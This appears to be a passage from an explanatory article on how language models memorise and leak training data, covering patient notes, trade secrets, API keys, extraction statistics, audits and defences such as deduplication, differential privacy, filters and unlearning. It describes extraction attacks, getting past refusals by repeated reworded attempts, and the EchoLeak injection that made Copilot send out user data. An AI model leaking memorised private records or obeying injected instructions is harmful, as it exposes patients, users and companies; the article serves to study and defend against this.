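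They could not be sure it was true, though. The scores cover only notes that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of them for abortion and HIV. Nearly half of the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of those in the training data. Given the appointment details, the model never wrongly disclosed HIV, but the test included only about 110 patients without it. A false-alarm rate of 2% could have gone unnoticed, and among the training patients it would produce more false disclosures than true ones.

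Counting copied text also exaggerates the harm. Standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, made up 36% of the tokens the model had memorised and reproduced from appointment details. And 45% of the memorised passages appeared in more than one patient's notes.

Doctors copy text from one note to the next. Among passages that were both medically revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. This weakens the argument that private records are safe because each appears only once.

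Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how common they are. They left names in the notes, although many hospitals would remove them before training. They also tested the model before any chatbot training, which might suppress some of the leaks. However, Xiong and colleagues cite a study of coding models in which text memorised during fine-tuning mostly survived the later training.

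A more recent experiment found much less memorisation. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small model on the records of 228,508 hospital patients. These records were timelines of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, with no written notes. For patients with depression, the researchers gave the model just enough of each timeline to identify the patient uniquely. At the point in training when the model predicted best, its continuations included depression 16.4% of the time for patients in the training data and 16.8% for other patients.

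In a second test, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained another copy of the model. As *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) explains, a model cannot infer a random string from general patterns, so recovering one is evidence of memorisation. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the model scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for the rest. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

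The two experiments are compatible. The model that leaked has about 180 times as many weights, and it was trained on prose containing names and appointment details that an attacker could use as a prompt. A hospital can reasonably conclude that a small model trained on coded records is much safer than a large one trained on identifiable notes, but it can't tell from these results which difference matters most.

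### Company secrets

Companies worry about losing source code, designs and business plans. America's Defend Trade Secrets Act and the European Union's trade secrets directive, both from 2016, protect such information only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Those steps might include passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can open a file.

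People often cite a 2023 report about Samsung as evidence that chatbots leak trade secrets. Korean media reported that employees in the company's semiconductor business had put confidential material into ChatGPT three times, soon after Samsung allowed them to use it. The material included source code and a meeting transcript. Samsung later banned such tools on company devices.

In these incidents, Samsung's own staff disclosed the material to OpenAI. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained a model on it or that another user extracted it. A meeting transcript pasted in only once would also be hard to extract.

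The Amazon report comes closer to describing an extraction. Business Insider reported in January 2023 that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff not to share confidential information with ChatGPT and had said that some of its output closely matched existing material. But ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and its main training data ended in 2021, so the resemblance is unlikely to have come from anything staff had typed into it. ChatGPT might have memorised public Amazon documents or produced similar text without having seen the originals.

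Typing a trade secret into a chatbot can still put its legal protection at risk. A company normally keeps that protection when it shares the secret with a supplier that has promised confidentiality. A consumer chatbot whose operator may train on users' conversations is less safe, and a company that let staff use one freely might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep its secrets. Samsung's ban and Amazon's warning would help those companies show that they had taken such steps.

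If an outsider extracted a trade secret, an American court would have to decide whether they had used improper means. These include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. Someone who only sent prompts to a chatbot might claim to have reverse engineered it, but the claim might fail if they had sent prompts on a large scale. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a database of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

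Extraction is a more realistic danger when a company fine-tunes a model on its own files. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on code containing private keys, 100 for each of five services. They prompted the models with altered versions of that code and recovered an average of 35 to 49 keys per hundred. Taking each model's most probable answer recovered 28 to 44, so a simple attack would have recovered most of these keys. *PrivCode* (2025) planted invented passwords, email addresses and other details in the training examples for coding models. One model leaked every type of detail once the examples had been repeated ten times. A password that programmers had copied into a dozen files might leak in the same way.

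The person who extracts confidential data might be an employee. If a company trains one assistant on every department's files, a junior programmer might obtain text from a payroll document that the file system would block them from opening. The programmer is allowed to use the assistant but not to see the document, so this would be a security breach in the ordinary sense.

### Is anyone stealing data this way?

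Sceptics can point out that thieves have easier ways to get keys. Leon's company obtained thousands of working keys by scanning web pages, while Zhao and colleagues report extracting six from commercial models and don't know whether any worked. Specialists quoted in ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found in a popular AI training dataset* blamed the keys in Common Crawl on poor credential management, which is a problem with or without language models.

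Users also give chatbots their secrets directly. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined real chatbot conversations about programming and found genuine keys in 111 of them. In 84 of those, the user had typed the key in. Some of the keys were still in use, so the researchers did not publish their list. Anyone who obtained such logs could read the keys without extracting anything from a model.

Companies sometimes expose logs like these by accident. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, containing more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. Du and colleagues describe how attackers can also extract text from a private database that a chatbot consults while answering. Attackers can get current documents this way, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

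AI agents can leak secrets too. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* warns that a coding agent can leak the same secret in four ways during one task, only one of which leaves a trace in the project's code. Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an interest in the warning, but outside researchers have found serious flaws of this kind, including EchoLeak, which they disclosed in June 2025. It allowed a malicious email to make Microsoft's Copilot send out a user's private data without the user clicking on anything.

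The sceptics are right that, so far, exposed databases and stolen passwords have revealed large amounts of private information, while the known extractions of confidential data from models have been experiments. But thefts from models could go unnoticed, because an attacker's prompts can resemble ordinary requests, and someone whose key is misused would probably blame the web page where they once published it. EchoLeak had no known victims either, yet Microsoft rated it Critical, one grade above its rating for the reconstruction of confidential training data.

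The argument about easier methods is also strongest for keys that are already public. It doesn't apply to the diagnoses that Ronaghi and colleagues recovered, which a patient's relatives could not have found by scanning the web. Those researchers kept all the patient text inside a secure system, and nobody outside could query their model. Patients would be at risk if a clinic put a similar model online or published its weights. Because the clinic could not revoke a leaked diagnosis as it could a key, it would need to test for such leaks before giving outsiders access.

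## How each view changes what is tested and what is fixed

A clinic testing its model before outsiders can use it has to decide what counts as a failure. A security engineer, a copyright lawyer and a privacy officer would set different tests, and the model could pass one and fail another.

A security engineer would start from a threat model and a budget, then try to extract the most damaging text the budget allows. One success would be enough to fail the model. A copyright lawyer would look in the outputs for a substantial part of an author's own expression and, in many disputes, would also ask how often ordinary users receive it.

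The privacy officer would pick one record, perhaps one that appears only once, and check whether anyone could recover it and learn something new from it. A diagnosis is much easier to guess than 50 tokens of a novel, so this test needs a comparison. Researchers who study counterfactual memorisation compare a model trained on a record with a model trained without it. If only the model trained on the record gets the diagnosis right, it probably learned the diagnosis from that record. Retraining a large model for every record would take far too much compute, so researchers train a few models that each leave out a whole batch of records, according to Xiong and colleagues.

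### Repeated attempts

Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so someone who fails to extract a passage can try again. If one attempt produces the passage with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.001, one attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. The chance of getting the passage at least once is 63% with 1,000 attempts and 99.3% with 5,000. The passage would be rare in ordinary chats, but if each attempt cost a tenth of a cent, a patient attacker could make 5,000 of them for $5.

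The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and p stays the same. Under greedy decoding, a second attempt just repeats the first. The attacker also has to notice when an attempt has worked, which is easy with a password but hard with a diagnosis.

Developers' technical reports usually give extraction rates based on a single greedy attempt per passage, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can miss passages a model is able to reproduce. In one example, the greedy output of the open-weight model Pythia 12B matched the original for 36 tokens, then diverged and never returned to it because the correct next token was only the second most probable. When the software instead picked each token at random from the 40 most probable, the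 model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

The researchers then tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the training data. With one greedy attempt per email, they extracted 1.3% of the test passages from Pythia 2.8B. With enough random attempts, the share rose to 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%. To check that these matches weren't just luck, they also tested emails from another collection. Of the training emails, 4.4% had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced within 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3% of the others.

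A greedy rate can also exaggerate the risk from somebody who asks only a few times, though it understates the risk from a patient attacker. If a tester requires 99.9% certainty of extracting each passage, Pythia 2.8B doesn't reach the greedy rate of 1.3% until after more than 169 attempts per passage. Greedy rates can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more with repeated random attempts.

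Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't say how many attempts a model should withstand. A developer might accept a model producing a stock phrase after ten attempts, but not a phone number. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes a toolkit for privacy audits that includes the same measure, so an auditor can set different limits for different kinds of text.

The choice of limit can change a result greatly. Cooper and colleagues calculated that someone making 100,000 attempts per passage could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* from Llama 3.1 70B, counting only passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word. Judging by a comparison with a newer novel by the same author, however, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book. A security engineer would report 12.3%, while a lawyer arguing that the weights contain the book would prefer 68.5%.

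### A rate across all chats

The probability p in the formula applies to one passage and one prompt. OpenAI's search found 24 copied passages in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, most of which had nothing to do with news articles, so that rate can't be used as p to conclude that an attacker needs about 2.5 million attempts.

Suppose one conversation in a million contains a prompt that can make the model reproduce a certain article, and that the prompt works half the time. The article then appears in one conversation in two million. But anyone who knows the prompt needs only two attempts on average to extract the article.

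Percentages of training documents can mislead in the same way. *Mimir* (2026) reports an audit of a small model trained on data that its developers considered permissible. The auditors used 1,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 prompts built from 50-token snippets of the training sources, then compared the outputs with 141 million training documents. Outputs from the ordinary prompts shared a run of at least 50 tokens with two documents, while outputs from the snippet prompts shared one with 847.

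That is a tiny share of the documents (0.0006%), but the auditors had sent only 2,000 targeted prompts. The number of matching documents doesn't show how many prompts succeeded, because one output can match several documents. Many of the longer matches were number sequences, formulas and code, which would not interest someone stealing private data or a novelist worried about copying.

### Copying under ordinary prompts

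Few researchers have measured how much chatbots copy when nobody is trying to make them. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured this in 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave the models 3,696 ordinary requests, such as for a travel post about Rwanda or a satire about bad coffee, and searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches to the responses of at least 50 characters.

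Such matches made up between about 7% of the output (for Google's Gemini) and just over 15% (for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus). The rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models. But 50 characters is only nine or ten words, and some of the matches were clichés like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Researchers usually set the minimum at 50 tokens, which is 150–200 characters. Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

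Some of the overlap came from memorisation. When the researchers asked the models for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the models' training ended as for later ones. People copied less than the models did on similar tasks, and the typical human text had no 50-character match. Film reviews were the exception. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped heavily with the web, the researchers found that 101 were copied from an older review on the same site and another 21 contained text from a different site.

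Novelists have less to fear from these results than people who write manuals. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap. Of the longest matches from each of nine models, six contained code. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

Aerni and colleagues found a 1,000-character match in one output in 10,000, a much higher rate than the 24 in 20 million found by OpenAI's expert. The two figures don't conflict, because Aerni and colleagues counted matches to any text on the web, while the expert looked for certain publishers' articles. Neither search could have found a memorised patient note, which would match nothing on the web.

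### An invented audit

Suppose auditors extract 1,000 different strings from a chatbot. Of these, 940 are boilerplate such as software licences and cookie notices, 50 are passages from copyrighted books and articles, 8 are private individuals' contact details, and 2 are passwords that still work. People with different jobs would summarise the audit differently.

| Reader | Headline | First step |
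|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Chatbot reveals two working passwords | Get the passwords changed |
| Copyright lawyer | Chatbot reproduces 50 protected passages | Identify the works and measure the passages |
| Data protection officer | Chatbot reveals eight sets of private contact details | Find out whether they are still public |
| Company press office | 94% of extracted text is harmless boilerplate | Issue a statement |

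All four headlines are true, but the press office's is the least useful because the percentage depends on when the auditors stopped. If they extracted another 9,000 licences and nothing else, boilerplate would rise to 99.4% of the total and passwords would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%, even though both passwords would still work.

The lawyer's headline result also needs to show how much text came from each work, because fifty 40-word passages from 50 novels would make a weaker copyright case than 50 consecutive pages of one novel.

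If the owners change the two passwords, they solve the engineer's problem within hours, but the other 58 strings that might matter to somebody remain in the model.

### Removing text before training

Removing duplicates would probably have prevented most of the 940 boilerplate extractions. Xiong and colleagues cite research finding that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. Deduplication therefore helps with security, copyright and privacy.

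Deduplication works less well on text that people repeat in altered forms. A developer can delete every duplicate copy of a famous novel and still train on thousands of reviews and fan sites that quote it. Deduplication also does little for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on the same notes several times, because each pass repeats every note. The fine-tuning method also affects the risk of memorisation. In one comparison that Xiong and colleagues describe, adjusting only a model's final layer carried the highest risk. Adjusting small added modules instead can reduce it.

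Filtering removes sensitive or protected text from the training data. It is the most reliable way to protect a secret, because a model can't memorise a password it wasn't trained on. Many access keys have a recognisable format, so software can find them. Private phone numbers are harder to filter out because software often can't distinguish them from a shop's number, as Desfontaines pointed out. Filtering out whole books helps their authors but leaves popular quotations in the data, as the tests of Phi 4 showed.

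A hospital gets this protection only if it removes the names before training. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) studied diffusion language models, a newer kind that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. They fine-tuned these models on text containing personal details and assumed that the attacker had a copy with the details blacked out. By prompting with that copy, the attacker could recover 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details as by prompting with only the text before each one. So a hospital that trained such a model on full notes and then shared redacted ones with researchers could be giving an attacker prompts that help recover the redacted details.

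### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Developers usually achieve it by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise whenever they update the weights. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for any outcome E,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ,

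and the same holds with S and S′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection.

Let E be the outcome that the model reproduces a particular patient's note. Suppose a model trained without the note would have a one-in-a-billion probability of doing this, ε is 2, and δ is small enough to ignore. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the note can raise the probability to at most 7.4 in a billion.

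Now suppose ten records contain the same text. Comparing a model trained on all ten with a model trained on none requires applying the inequality ten times. The factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the upper limit rises to about 49%. The model may still not reproduce the text, but differential privacy no longer gives much assurance that it won't. The method therefore protects rare records much better than often-repeated text such as famous novels.

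The protection therefore depends on what counts as a record. The family-practice patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had about 14 notes each. If the clinic treated each note as a record, a diagnosis that appeared in all 14 would get weak protection. To protect it better, the clinic would have to treat all of a patient's notes as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ about one in ten billion, and each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents, it found no detectable memorisation. Training with differential privacy lowered the model's quality to about that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Because the guarantee applies to single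 sequences, it strongly protects a phone number that appears on one old web page, but not one that appears on hundreds of pages.

Some researchers hoped that differential privacy would also solve the copyright problem. If a model would probably have produced the same text without seeing a book, it is hard to say that it copied the book. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that differential privacy is too restrictive because it stops a model from learning much from any one book, while copyright law lets people learn a book's facts and ideas, and sometimes quote or parody it. They also argue that it fails to protect a book whose text reached the model through someone else's document.

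The second objection is especially strong for the books that models memorise best, since people quote those most. Differentially private training is also an expensive safeguard against copying, according to experiments in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024).

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a looser standard that covers only outputs. For each copyrighted work, they compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. For any prompt, the model may be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe one to produce something similar to the work, where k is small. They point out that a model whose weights encoded its entire training set would completely violate differential privacy, but might not infringe copyright if it never output the text.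 The Munich court would disagree, because it treats memorised text in the weights as a copy.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can meet this standard and still let a user copy training data word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so a user can recover a little of a work with each prompt and put the pieces together, much as repeated attempts can succeed even when p is low.

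Cohen also proved that differential privacy protects careful users from copying by accident if the developer first deduplicates the training data for copyright. The developer would have to find adaptations of a work as well as identical files, which Cohen accepts is unrealistic for the enormous datasets behind large models. Cohen agrees with Elkin-Koren and colleagues that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, but says nobody was proposing that. The proof covers one risk to users, but not whether the developer was allowed to train on the books.

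### Refusals, filters and limits on use

Refusals and output filters cost much less than retraining. A filter typically compares a chatbot's output with protected text and blocks long matches. This addresses much of the copyright concern about ordinary users, and it would help the 50 authors more than the other two groups in the audit.

Exact matching is easy to get around, however. Lemley and Cooper cite *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), in which Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every word-for-word match with the training data. The model still leaked memorised text with small changes, sometimes without any special prompting. Such altered text can still infringe a novel's copyright or reveal a patient's diagnosis.

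A filter can help an attacker. If it blocks only text from the training data, a blocked answer suggests that the model was about to output a real record rather than an invented one. Aerni and colleagues warn about this kind of indirect leak. They also saw Gemini return an error for some copied text and OpenAI's models stop mid-sentence, but long matches still got through.

Instructing the models not to copy existing text reduced Llama's average overlap from about 16% to about 6%, and that of the GPT and Claude models by at least three percentage points. But the models still sometimes reproduced passages of 600–700 characters. The instruction might therefore satisfy someone worried about average behaviour, but not a security engineer looking for the worst case.

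The formula for repeated attempts also applies to refusals. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000, somebody who tries 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance of getting past the refusal at least once. Ahmed and colleagues got past GPT-4.1's refusals in roughly this way, but they varied the wording each time, so the formula doesn't fit exactly.

Hayes and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests a user can make. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of extracting a passage, a user who gets ten attempts has only about a 1% chance of success. But if 500 people make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one of them gets the passage is 99.3%. These limits are therefore more helpful against one attacker than against copying by many users, and they do not protect an open-weight model.

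### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer contains a particular text. In principle, this would satisfy everyone, including the Munich court. Lemley and Cooper consider it very difficult and perhaps impossible to do completely, and warn that it can damage the model in unexpected ways.

Further training does not reliably remove memorised text. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned their models again, and the earlier memorisation survived. Nolte and colleagues edited a fact out of a model, but the model gave it again when they reworded the question. Anyone who claims to have removed a patient's note would therefore need to test more than the prompt that first revealed it.

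*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues for methods that reduce copying without changing the trained model. These methods avoid the cost of retraining, but the memorised text stays in the weights. A novelist who only wants a chatbot to stop printing her book might accept that, but a hospital planning to publish its model's weights could not.

### Licences and notice

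A licence deals with copyright by making the copying lawful, but it doesn't change what the model outputs. Fifty authors who had agreed to the training and to short quotations would have little to complain about in the audit. But the passwords would still work and the eight people's phone numbers would still be in a chatbot, and a publisher has no power to waive the privacy of someone mentioned in a book.

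Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers could find everyone whose work a model has partly memorised and agree terms with them. They cite the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who argues that each book adds so little to a model's value that negotiating for it would cost too much. Songs are easier to license because a collecting society such as GEMA can license a whole catalogue at once. Developers can also avoid the problem by training only on text they are free to use, as Mimir's developers did, though such text can still contain personal details.

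Telling the people affected doesn't change the model, but it lets them protect themselves. People whose passwords were exposed can change them. A person in hiding can get a new phone number, and an author can ask for payment or sue. A patient may at least want to know that a relative could have seen their diagnosis.

In coordinated disclosure, researchers notify only the company that runs the model, which has little reason to pass the news on to an author who might sue it. But auditors who find a password that still works can go directly to the service that issued it, as Leon's company did, without waiting for the AI company.
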